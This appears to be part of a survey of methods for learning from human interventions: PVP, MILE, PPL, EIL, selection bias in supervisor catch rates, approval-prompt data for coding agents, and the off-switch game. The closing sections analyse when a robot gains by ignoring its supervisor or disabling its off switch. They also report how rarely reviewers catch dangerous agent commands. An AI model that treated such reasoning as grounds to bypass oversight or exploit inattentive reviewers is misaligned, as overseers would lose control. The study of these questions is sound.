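In this formula, a high Q means a good action. The average is over the actions a′ that she expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability and maps zero to one half. So she is likely to step in when her own action would be much better than the one she expects from the robot.

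The learner has no access to Q. MILE assumes that her probability of choosing an action, π_h(a | s), grows exponentially with its value. The difference in value between two actions then equals ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s), so MILE doesn't need Q. The remaining unknowns are her policy and her mental model of the robot. MILE trains a neural network for each, and the policy network becomes the robot's new policy.

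For example, suppose a supervisor would brake with a probability of 90% and drive on with a probability of 10%, and c is 1. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot will brake, the predicted probability of a takeover is 71%. If she thinks the chance is 95%, it falls to 17%. A trusting supervisor's silence is therefore weaker evidence that the robot did the right thing. Effort has a similar effect. If she thinks the chance is 20% but c is 2, the probability of a takeover is 36%.

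The training loss is an average of two parts:

J = ½ J_takeover + ½ J_action

J_takeover measures how badly the model predicted, at every step, whether she would take over. J_action is the average of −ln π(a_h | s) over her corrections a_h, which is the ordinary behavioural cloning loss. Silent steps affect the policy through J_takeover.

Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with HG-DAgger, RLIF and other methods on a lunar lander and three simulated robot-arm tasks. After one round of training on 15 episodes, MILE had the best result or tied for it in all four tasks. However, the simulated supervisors decided when to intervene using the formula that MILE assumes, which favours MILE. The other methods also had no demonstrations, which they normally start from. When Korkmaz and Bıyık supplied demonstrations in one task, the imitation methods became competitive with MILE but levelled off at about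 the expert's success rate.

The tests with people are more informative. In one, a person taught a real robot arm to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the other imitation methods hardly improved. In a study of ten people, who took over in 30–40% of steps, MILE predicted the takeovers better than an ordinary neural network and better than always guessing that there would be no takeover.

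MILE uses only the current state and assumes that the supervisor accurately understands the robot's policy. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that real people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that its eight participants stepped in when progress stalled rather than after a single bad action.

### Proxy value propagation

A simpler approach is to assign values directly and let a standard learning algorithm spread them. In 2023, Peng, Mo and colleagues, in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, did this with the method they call PVP. While the supervisor holds down the takeover button, the software records her action a_h and the action a_n that the learner would have taken. Only hers reaches the car. Training pulls the score of her action towards +1 and that of the learner's action towards −1:

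J = E_takeover[(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²] + E_all[(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²]

The learner then picks the action with the highest score. AIM's gate uses almost the same formula with the signs reversed. The second term covers all steps, including the silent ones, and contains no reward. It pulls the score of each step towards the discounted score of the best action available next.

Peng and colleagues first tried giving a reward of +1 whenever the human acted. This taught the learner nothing useful, because it could collect the reward by misbehaving until the human took over. PVP attaches its labels to particular actions instead, but the second term may leave some of this problem in place. If the supervisor's correction has a score of 1 and γ is 0.99, as in their experiments, the formula pulls the learner's last step before the takeover towards 0.99 and a step ten places earlier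 towards 0.90. If the rally car's supervisor takes over ten steps after it enters the bend too fast, the fast entry would get a high score because she recovered skilfully. RLIF gives the same entry a negative value. Teegavarapu and colleagues also add a bonus to human corrections, but they keep a second value function so that the bonus can't spread back to the steps that caused the takeover.

In practice PVP performed well. Five students supervised learners in several driving simulators, and the most detailed comparison used MetaDrive, which tests the trained policy on roads it has not met before:

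| Method | Human steps | Total steps | Success | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 30,000 | 30,000 | 7% | 2.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 5% | 2.0 |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 86% | 0.9 |
| PVP without the second term | 13,500 | 40,500 | 22% | 1.3 |
| Human driver | – | – | 97% | 0.4 |

The second term accounts for most of PVP's success, and silent steps affect the scores only through it. In CARLA, another simulator, discarding the silent steps lowered the success rate from 73% to 33%. Peng and colleagues report no repeated runs for these ablations, but the differences are large. In MetaDrive, a drive counts as a success if the car reaches the destination, even after a crash, and the PVP car still crashed about once per drive. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) adapts the method to real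 robots, again without a reward function or any pretraining.

The proof that accompanies PVP concerns safety during training. Let κ be the share of steps at which the learner does something undesirable and the supervisor fails to step in. Let ψ be the share of steps at which she intervenes and ε the error rate of her own actions. The expected number of violations, with later ones discounted, is then at most

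(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, ψ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.4 if κ is 0.1% and 1.3 if κ is 1%. Missed interventions account for more than three-quarters of the second figure. The bound doesn't cover what the learner does after training, when nobody is there to intervene.

### Predicting the rest of the mistake

A driver who is about to hit a parked car will probably make the same mistake for several more steps. HG-DAgger has to wait for a correction at each of those steps. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (PPL) extends each correction to states that the learner would have reached if nobody had stopped it:

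1. Once a second, or every ten steps, the software predicts where the car will go if it keeps repeating its proposed action a_n. It draws this path on the supervisor's screen.
2. If the path leads to a crash or another failure, she takes over for the next ten steps.
3. At each of those steps, the software stores her action a_h. It also predicts the next L states that the learner would have reached by repeating a_n.
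4. For the current state and each predicted one, it records a preference for a_h over a_n.

With L = 4, a ten-step takeover produces 10 actions to copy and 50 preferences. The loss combines the two:

J = −E[ln σ(β ln π(a_h | s̃) − β ln π(a_n | s̃))] − E[ln π(a_h | s)]

Here s̃ is a current or predicted state, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term makes the supervisor's action more likely relative to the learner's, with β controlling how sharply. The second term is behavioural cloning.

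The preferences for predicted states are guesses, because she chose her action for the state she was actually in. A gentle turn that avoids an obstacle ten metres away may not avoid it at two metres. The paper proves that the learner's loss of reward relative to the human is at most proportional to

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

where ε is the training error, δ_pref measures how wrong the guesses are, and δ_dist measures how far the states in the preference data differ from those the learner visits. A larger L covers more of the dangerous states but makes the guesses worse. In MetaDrive, the success rate peaked at L = 4.

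With human supervisors and 10,000 steps of driving, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Human steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |

Training with PPL took 12 minutes. In ablations with a trained network as the supervisor, PPL succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% for cloning alone and 4% for the preferences alone. Replacing either action in the preferences with a random one cut the success rate to 45% or less, so the learner needs both the preferred action and the rejected one. Replacing the simulator's predictions with a simple model of the car's motion made almost no difference.

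EIL's 1% is surprising after the results on the model car. It did much better at wiping a table with a simulated robot arm, scoring 53% against PVP's 58%, so its labels can be useful. On the model car, the learner chose between a few manoeuvres using a few well-chosen features. In MetaDrive it receives 259 sensor values and produces continuous steering and acceleration, which may make wrongly sorted steps more damaging.

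### When silence misleads

The four methods interpret silence differently, so an imperfect supervisor harms them in different ways:

| Method | What silence means | If she is slow | If she is lenient | If she looks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | The steps were good enough, apart from the last few before a takeover | Early mistakes count as good enough | Everything she tolerates counts as good enough | Violations count as good enough |
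| MILE | Her own action would not have been better by enough to justify the effort | Steps before the takeover count as evidence that her action was little better | The effort c can account for this, if the programmer sets it correctly | Violations count as evidence that she saw no need to act |
| PVP | The steps suited her, but they get no label of their own | Mistakes can inherit a high score from the late correction | Tolerated actions never receive −1 | Violations never receive −1 |
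| PPL | Nothing, because the algorithm stores no silent steps | Labels start at the takeover, so the original mistake gets none | Fewer labels, but no false ones | No labels |

If the supervisor in the ten-step episode reacted two steps later, they would take over at step 10. EIL would then mark steps 8 and 9 as bad and treat the turns towards the edge at steps 6 and 7 as good enough. Marking more steps as bad would include those turns, but when the supervisor reacts quickly, it would also mark harmless driving as bad. Spencer and colleagues report that poorly chosen fractions gradually reduce EIL's performance to about the level of HG-DAgger.

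For a safety constraint, a false label can be worse than a missing one. Suppose tile B1 is forbidden, and the robot crosses it while its owner is looking at her phone. EIL would record the move as good enough, which is evidence that the tile is permitted. PPL would record nothing, so the crossing would not change what the robot has learned about the tile. None of the four methods estimates whether the supervisor was paying attention.

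Spencer and colleagues varied the strictness of their simulated supervisor and found that a middle setting taught the car best. A very strict supervisor prevented mistakes the car could have learned from, and a very lenient one gave it hardly any feedback. In another test, on a car-racing game, the simulated supervisor judged similar-looking scenes very differently, and both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

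Zhu and colleagues try to repair the labels by asking the supervisor how late she was. Her answer, which she can give after the session, represents her threshold α, the accumulated error she let pass before acting. If a stretch of driving made her step in, its total error must have exceeded α. If she stayed silent during another stretch with the same or a lower threshold, the total error there must have been smaller. The algorithm learns a cost for each state and action from such pairs. It makes no comparison if the silent stretch had a higher threshold. For example, driving that led to a takeover at a threshold of 3 was worse than a silent stretch at a threshold of 2, but not necessarily worse than one at 5.

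These comparisons alone constrain the cost too weakly, so Zhu and colleagues add random noise to the supervisor's actions and train the model to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. The policy then learns to copy the corrections and to keep the estimated cost low in every state, including those where nobody intervened. In simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid robot, the method reduced crashes compared with methods that ignore delays, without making the learner worse at its task. However, it relies on the supervisor to judge how late she was. If she never noticed a violation, she will report the threshold she meant to apply, and the algorithm will assign too low a cost to that stretch.

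## When people intervene and what goes unrecorded

If a supervisor overlooks a violation, the log looks the same as if nothing had gone wrong. The violations she stops aren't a random sample of those that occurred, because some kinds are easier to catch than others. Statisticians call this selection bias.

A hazard enters the record as an intervention only if the learner reaches it and the supervisor notices it, judges it bad enough to act on and acts in time. The rate of stops that Pronovost and colleagues defined adds up the learner's visits, d(s, a), multiplied by the supervisor's probability of stepping in, φ(s, a). Dividing each product by that total gives the distribution of the recorded interventions:

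P(s, a | intervention) = d(s, a) · φ(s, a) / Σ d(s′, a′) · φ(s′, a′)

The log contains only the product of how often the learner makes a kind of mistake and how often the supervisor catches it, so a mistake may be rare in the log because either rate is low.

### Two hazards on the same road

Suppose a car drifts towards parked vehicles 100 times and enters icy bends too fast 100 times. The drifting is easy to see, and the supervisor stops it 90 times. She notices the ice only 25 times, thinks it serious enough to act on 20 times, and reacts in time 10 times.

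| Hazard | Times it occurred | Interventions | Silent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting towards parked vehicles | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Entering an icy bend too fast | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The two hazards are equally common, but people intervene nine times as often for one as for the other. An algorithm that treats a lack of intervention as acceptance, as EIL does, labels 90 of the icy approaches as acceptable and only 10 as bad. A classifier trained on those labels would predict that the speed is usually acceptable. More data would not help, because it would still add nine false labels for every true one.

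### Inverse-probability weighting

If the programmer knows the catch rates, inverse-probability weighting can undo the distortion. The programmer counts each intervention as 1/φ cases, where φ is the catch rate, so the 90 interventions for drifting count as 90/0.9 = 100 and the 10 on ice count as 10/0.1 = 100. Each stop on ice represents ten violations, nine of them hidden among the silent steps, so for each stop the programmer also subtracts nine from the number of acceptable cases.

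Medical records have the same problem. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. A file with no diagnosis may belong to a healthy patient or to an ill one whom nobody tested. The probability that a true case gets a label is its propensity score:

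e(x) = P(labelled | true case with attributes x)

For interventions, the true cases are violations, and the propensity score is the rate at which the supervisor catches them. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that the labelled cases may be the more obvious ones, like the drifting car.

Weighting fails when the catch rate is zero, because there are no interventions to multiply. It is also unreliable when the rate is very low. With a 10% catch rate, the number of stops in 100 icy approaches typically varies by about 3 either side of 10, so the weighted estimate varies by about 30 either side of 100. With a 1% catch rate, there is a 37% chance that the supervisor stops none of the 100 approaches.

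The catch rate is usually unknown. Ten interventions could come from 100 violations at a catch rate of 10% or from 20 violations at 50%, and the log looks the same either way. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that unbiased learning is possible if the programmer understands how cases come to be labeled, and otherwise requires further assumptions. A rough correction may still be better than none, since Bekker and colleagues found that accounting for selection improved their classifiers even when they didn't know how the selection worked. The takeover formula in *MILE* could provide a rough estimate of the catch rate.

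Inattention is harder to correct for. Suppose the supervisor catches nearly every icy approach when watching the road and none when looking at her phone. If the log doesn't record which she was doing, no weight based on the car's position and speed will be right. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) describes the correction as impossible when labelling depends on variables missing from the data. These methods also assume that every label marks a true case, but supervisors sometimes stop harmless behaviour.

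A researcher can measure a catch rate directly by planting known mistakes and counting how many the supervisor stops. Without planted mistakes, the researcher has to work out what makes people step in.

### Stalled progress

For Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. All eight were familiar with operating robots remotely. People controlled the arm for about a fifth of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs.

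The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used it to estimate the value V(s) of each state, which is higher the closer the robot is to success. Before people stepped in, the robot's progress over the preceding steps, V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}), had levelled off or turned negative. Measured with the same reference policy, the robot's individual actions looked almost the same when people took over as at other times. They should have looked worse if people were reacting to individual bad actions.

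Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple model. If the progress over the last k steps is below a threshold δ, a person intervenes with probability α, and otherwise with probability β. They compared it on new data with a rule based on the quality of a single action and with random guesses at the human rate:

| Model | Share of real interventions predicted | Share of predictions that were right |
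|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 61% | 18% |
| Quality of a single action | 45% | 11% |
| Random at the human rate | 8% | 8% |

The progress model is the best of the three, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted did not happen, so weights based on it would be rough.

The participants had also been introduced to the intervention protocol, which may have influenced when they intervened. The tasks, such as lifting an object or putting a can in its place, involved no forbidden actions. The results therefore don't show that people wait for a stall before preventing an accident. A supervisor who did wait for a stall would miss the same violations that Reward-DAgger's gate misses.

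A second dataset supports the finding that people judge more than the current moment. In their block-fitting study, Wang and colleagues found that the preceding motion helped predict when people would step in. Seven features of the motion together predicted this better than path efficiency alone. A catch rate that depends only on the current state and action is therefore a simplification, and a programmer who wants accurate weights has to include the recent past in x.

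People can intervene at different rates even in similar situations. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from real roads that drivers repeatedly override an automatic speed control at particular bends but not at comparable ones. If the speed control treated the lack of an override as approval, it would learn that the same speed was both acceptable and unacceptable on bends of the same shape. Schwager and colleagues therefore adjust the speed separately at each location. Most of these interventions expressed a speed preference in free-flowing traffic and were not needed for safety, so a log that doesn't record the reason mixes preferences with safety limits.

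### Corrections that lose ground

According to *Physical AI*, adding corrections to the training data helps only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures. Q-OIL's data cast doubt on the accuracy of corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the number of steps the robot would then need to reach the goal by the number it would need after the best action in the same state, so the best possible score is 1. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16.

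They also measured how far each whole takeover moved the robot towards its goal. In 83% of takeovers, the robot progressed more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30.1% it ended up further from success. The human's action was better than the robot's own in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

These figures probably exaggerate how bad the corrections were. The reference policy had learned one way of doing each task, and people sometimes used another, such as gripping an object from the other side. A sound correction can score badly because it leads away from the policy's solution. But demonstrators could also have chosen other solutions, and their actions scored much better by the same measure. Difficult starting positions alone don't explain the corrections' worse scores, because the measure compares actions taken from the same state.

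HG-DAgger copies the corrections it receives, so poor ones limit what it can learn. When Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated a supervisor whose actions always led to success, HG-DAgger was competitive with their method. It fell behind as the supervisor got worse.

### Rankings that depend on the simulated supervisor

Researchers often test intervention methods on simulated supervisors because experiments with people are slow, but an unrealistic simulation can change which method looks best. To find out how much this matters, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods on two tasks, in 48 runs, and ranked the methods by their final success rates. They repeated the comparison with three simulated supervisors, whose interventions followed the three models in the table above.

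Only the progress model produced the same ranking of methods as the real people, a rank correlation of 1. The supervisor that judged single actions favoured HG-DAgger. The random supervisor favoured HIL, a reinforcement learning method that stores human corrections among its training data. With real people, both HIL and RLIF failed to learn within the number of steps allowed.

This weakens some of the evidence for earlier methods. Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated supervisors that stepped in when a single action was worse than their own by some margin. Most of the simulated supervisors that Pronovost and colleagues used to compare RLIF with RIFT followed the same rule. The methods might rank differently with human supervisors. Q-OIL's own ranking is also limited evidence, because it comes from four people and two of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL.

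### Late reactions

People often intervene late even when they are trying to be prompt. Delays arose naturally while Zhu and colleagues were collecting driving data. Sometimes the supervisor didn't react in time, or saw the car slowly making a mistake and waited to see whether it would recover. In some cases she took the wheel too late to prevent a crash.

To measure how delay in taking over affects learning, researchers trained a simulated humanoid robot with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size. They used a program as the supervisor so they could control how much error built up before each takeover. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. The robot's runs also failed about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

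Late takeovers do more damage if the algorithm counts the lack of an earlier intervention as approval. On a simulated four-lane highway with human supervisors, cars trained with EIL crashed or left the road in every test run, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger. This happened even though Zhu and colleagues had excluded the 30 steps before each takeover from those EIL treats as good. The EIL cars also drove the fastest, which fits the researchers' explanation that EIL underestimated the harm of risky behaviour that nobody had stopped.

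Zhu and colleagues' method, which asks the supervisor how late she was, reduced the failure rate to 34%. She grades each takeover from 1 to 4. A 1 means the car had made a minor mistake, a 2 that it would have crashed within ten steps, a 3 that it needed immediate help, and a 4 that the crash had happened or was unavoidable. When the researchers replaced her grades with the delay they had asked her to aim for, the failure rate rose to 58%. Even with these poorer labels, the method beat the alternatives on this road.

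Schwager and colleagues correct for delay without asking anyone. Their algorithm assumes that drivers react late, so it moves the start of each intervention back by half the intervention's length, up to three seconds. If a driver presses the accelerator between 100 and 140 metres along a road, the algorithm moves the start back to 80 metres. It also assumes that drivers react too strongly, so it sets the new target speed to the average of the driver's speed and the original speed. If she drove at 60 km/h where the car would have chosen 50, the new target is 55, and she can intervene again on the next trip if she still dislikes it.

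In a driving simulator, 43 people were more satisfied with this version than with one that didn't learn, and they intervened less often. The method suits comfort better than safety. If 60 km/h is right and a driver simply prefers 50, 55 is a reasonable compromise. But if a driver brakes from 60 to 40 because of a hidden junction, a target of 50 may still be dangerous.

### Robots that look competent

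Catch rates also depend on how good the supervisor thinks the learner is. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people were more likely to catch a robot's mistakes when the robot was competent. They had expected people to trust a competent robot and miss its occasional mistakes.

They asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that put shapes into holes of matching colours. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm at any time. Participants thought that the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan. For half of the participants, the plan would succeed on 75% of attempts, and for the other half on 25%. Because the researchers had planned the failures, they could count the ones that people let through:

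| | Robot planned to succeed 75% of the time | Robot planned to succeed 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement left when people stepped in | 14–16% | 4–5% |

The last row leaves out a version of the arm that moved misleadingly. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of a problem, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

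If people respond in the same way to a robot that improves over time, its early and late records will not be comparable. As it becomes more skilled, people will stop smaller errors and more harmless movements, so the learner may infer that the limits have become stricter. The study doesn't test this directly, because each participant saw only one level of skill.

How reliably a lack of correction indicates success also depends on how often the robot fails. From the rates in the table, an uncorrected attempt was a failure about 1% of the time with the competent robot and about 26% of the time with the other. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to trust a lack of correction less when the robot is competent, based on reported rates of 7% and 4%. Those two rates do not fit the rest of their results, and researchers should probably trust it more when the robot is competent.

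They also argue that a missed correction is worse for learning than a needless one. A person who corrects a successful movement still guides the arm to the right hole, whereas a missed failure may enter the data as correct behaviour. This argument is weaker for a bare veto, which doesn't show the learner what to do instead. If the veto was needless, the learner can wrongly infer that the action is prohibited.

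### Permission prompts for coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask the user to approve each command before running it, so the user can veto harmful ones. Since the agent waits for an answer, catching a dangerous command depends mainly on reading the approval prompt.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That is probably part of the explanation, but most individual commands are also safe, and users may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently.

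In a controlled study that gives a clearer measure of attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The share who rejected it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

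Anthropic sells an automated alternative to these prompts and published the figures to explain why it was making that alternative the default, so it has an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts when it appeared may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

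Wang and colleagues' participants, by contrast, missed fewer failures in the second half of the session than in the first. One difference is that their robot had planned failures in at least a quarter of its attempts, which gave people a regular reason to watch, while the testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of safe ones. If people stop watching because failures are rare, they will supervise a coding agent less carefully as it improves.

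Some commands never reach a reviewer. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. In that mode, people catch nothing at the prompt, and no weighting of the recorded data can recover the vetoes they would have made.

Users who skip the approval prompts may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. Over a similar range, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent while it is working rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

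This is plausible, but people who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up are unusually heavy users, and they may have worked differently from the beginning. The change also affects the timing of vetoes, since rejecting a prompt stops a command before it runs, while an interruption may come after the command has done damage.

People seem to interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic's model Claude assigned the reasons, so the shares are approximate. An agent that treated every interruption as a sign that its action was unsafe would wrongly learn that many acceptable actions are forbidden.

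A change in the number of interruptions can be equally hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff interrupted the agent an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably made fewer mistakes, but the staff may also have watched it less closely. The count can't separate these explanations because it depends on both how often the agent makes mistakes and how often staff catch them.

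### What an approval is worth

The testers' catch rate makes it possible to estimate how much an approval reveals about a command. Suppose that 1% of commands are dangerous and that reviewers block 13.6% of those. Suppose also that they block 2% of safe commands, a figure that Anthropic's study did not measure. Out of 10,000 commands, the results would be:

| | Approved | Vetoed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
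| Dangerous | 86.4 | 13.6 | 100 |
| Safe | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |
| Share that is dangerous | 0.88% | 6.4% | 1% |

Approval lowers the probability that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.88%, and a veto raises it to 6.4%. After 50 prompts, when the catch rate is 5%, these probabilities are 0.97% and 2.5%. The decisions in the table could carry at most 0.15 bits each, by the binary entropy formula used earlier for a veto, but they carry only about 0.002 bits about whether a command is dangerous.

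An agent that learned from these decisions would be trained on 86 dangerous commands labelled as acceptable and 14 labelled as forbidden. Inverse-probability weighting would multiply each veto by 1/0.136, or about 7.4. This would bring the weighted count of vetoed dangerous commands back to about 100, but it would also raise the count of mistaken vetoes from 198 to about 1,456. To remove those, the programmer would also need to know how often reviewers block each kind of safe command.

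A more attentive reviewer who blocked 90% of dangerous commands and still only 2% of safe ones would lower the risk that an approved command is dangerous to 0.10%, and 31% of her vetoes would be for dangerous commands. How strongly an approval indicates safety therefore depends heavily on who gave it and when, but a log that stores only "approved" omits both.

### Near-misses missing from demonstrations

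A demonstration records what the person does throughout, so the AI doesn't have to interpret a lack of intervention. But demonstrations include only the states that the demonstrator reaches, which biases the sample. A good driver keeps away from parked vehicles and slows down before icy bends, so 200 demonstrated drives may never show a car passing too close to a parked vehicle or entering an icy bend too fast. The supervised car's record contains 90 interventions for one of these hazards and 10 for the other.

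The missing cases include near-misses and recoveries, and better drivers record fewer of both in their demonstrations. If data collectors also discard untidy drives and record them again, they remove the few recoveries they had.

Weighting can help here too. Suppose the demonstrator runs wide on one bend in 1,000 and the learner on one in ten. The programmer can give each demonstrated recovery 100 times its normal weight, so that the training data match the situations the learner will face. But 1,000 demonstrated bends may include only one recovery, and all of that weight would then rest on a single example. If the demonstrator never runs wide, there are no recoveries to weight, just as there are no interventions to weight for a hazard that the supervisor never catches.

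The two records can also contradict each other. A careful driver may slow down at every bend in freezing weather, whether or not she sees ice, so her demonstrations show a safe speed for the icy bend. When she supervises the car instead, she has to recognise the danger in time to intervene, and on 90 of the 100 fast approaches she does not. An algorithm that learned from both records and treated a lack of intervention as acceptance would have her slow driving to copy, but also 90 labels marking the higher speed as acceptable.

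## Whether interventions reveal what people value

The driver in the last example slowed down for the ice when she was driving, but let the learner take the same bend too fast. She wanted a safe drive both times, yet the two records suggest different preferences. To work out what she wants, a learner needs a theory of how her wishes affect the way she drives, when she intervenes and when she doesn't. One optimistic theory is that all three are choices from which a learner can infer a reward function.

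### Interventions as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put this theory into a formula. They assume that a person who gives a robot feedback picks an option c* from a set of options C, often without thinking about the alternatives. A reward function scores trajectories and not button presses, so a function ψ translates each option into the trajectory it stands for. The probability of her choice is then

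P(c* | r, C) = e^(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ e^(β · r(ψ(c)))

The sum covers every option c in C, r is the total reward of a trajectory, and β describes how reliably she picks the best option. Scobee and Sastry's model of a demonstrator has the same form, with whole trajectories as the options. Demonstrations, corrections and stops differ in what she could have chosen instead:

| Feedback | Options | Trajectory that each option stands for |
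|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot at that moment | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Off, or doing nothing | Off: the robot stays where it is until the run ends. Doing nothing: the robot completes its planned path |

Suppose that on the four-by-four floor, reaching D1 earns 10 points, each move loses 1 and stepping on B1 loses an unknown amount w. No other tile affects the score, and the owner always picks the best option. The direct route is worth 7 − w, the five-move detour is worth 5 and standing still is worth 0. If she demonstrates the detour, w must be at least 2. If she pushes the robot up to A2 as it sets off to the right, its route becomes the detour, so the bound is the same. If she switches it off at A1,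 w must be at least 7, because she preferred abandoning the errand to letting the robot step on B1.

A stop can therefore reveal more about the size of a harm than a demonstration does, but it can't reveal a strict limit. With β = 1, the formula gives a 12% chance of a stop if w is 5 and 95% if w is 10. For any w above 20, the chance is practically 100%, so the stop looks the same whether crossing B1 carries a 20-point penalty or is forbidden however large the reward. To show the difference, the owner would have to keep stopping the robot as the reward for crossing B1 grew.

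The learner also has to guess which options the person had. If the owner could have steered the robot onto the detour, worth 5, it is odd that she switched it off, worth 0. Perhaps steering took too much effort, or the detour had a problem. Jeon and colleagues call the decision between kinds of feedback a "meta-choice" and propose learning from it too. They warn that a wrong guess about the options can lead to a wrong reward function. For instance, if a supervisor does nothing because she is looking at her phone, the learner may mistake her inaction for a choice.

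If each piece of feedback depends only on the reward function, the learner can combine demonstrations, corrections and stops by multiplying their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues also let a simulated robot choose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations worked best while the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons between two trajectories worked better later, for fine-tuning.

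### The off-switch game

If a stop is evidence about what a person wants, a machine that is meant to serve her has a reason to let her stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what it is. The robot is considering an action worth U to her, where U may be negative. It has three options:

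- It can act at once, without giving her a chance to object. The result is worth U.
- It can propose the action and wait. She either allows it, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.
- It can switch itself off, for 0.

If the human allows every good action and stops every harmful one, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. Waiting has this advantage because the human's decision depends on U. The robot would gain nothing by exposing itself to shutdowns unrelated to U, such as lightning strikes.

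Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −15. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 4.5 = 2.5. If the human never makes mistakes, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 7, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error by setting the probability that she allows the action at 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). Here a larger β means more error, the reverse of its meaning in Jeon and colleagues' formula. The model gives these results for the example:

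| β | Allows the good action | Allows the harmful action | Value of waiting | Gain over acting at once | Chance that a stopped action was harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 7.0 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 5 | 88% | 5% | 6.0 | 3.5 | 77% |
| 20 | 62% | 32% | 2.9 | 0.4 | 44% |
| 40 | 56% | 41% | 2.1 | −0.4 | 37% |

As the human makes more mistakes, the robot learns less about U from a stop and has less reason to wait. At β = 40, a stop raises the robot's estimate of the chance of harm only from 30% to 37%, and the robot does better by ignoring her.

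Overconfidence can also lead a robot to bypass a much better supervisor. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8.75. With β at 5, waiting is worth only 8.33, because the supervisor would wrongly stop a good action 12% of the time. Sometimes ignoring the human is right, as in the paper's example of a car that drives a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. But the same calculation leads a robot to bypass a competent adult if its confidence is misplaced. Making the robot less certain can help, but a robot that is too unsure of what people want is of little use to them.

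The game also leaves out other ways to learn about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any robot belief and any pattern of human error, and calls the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic.

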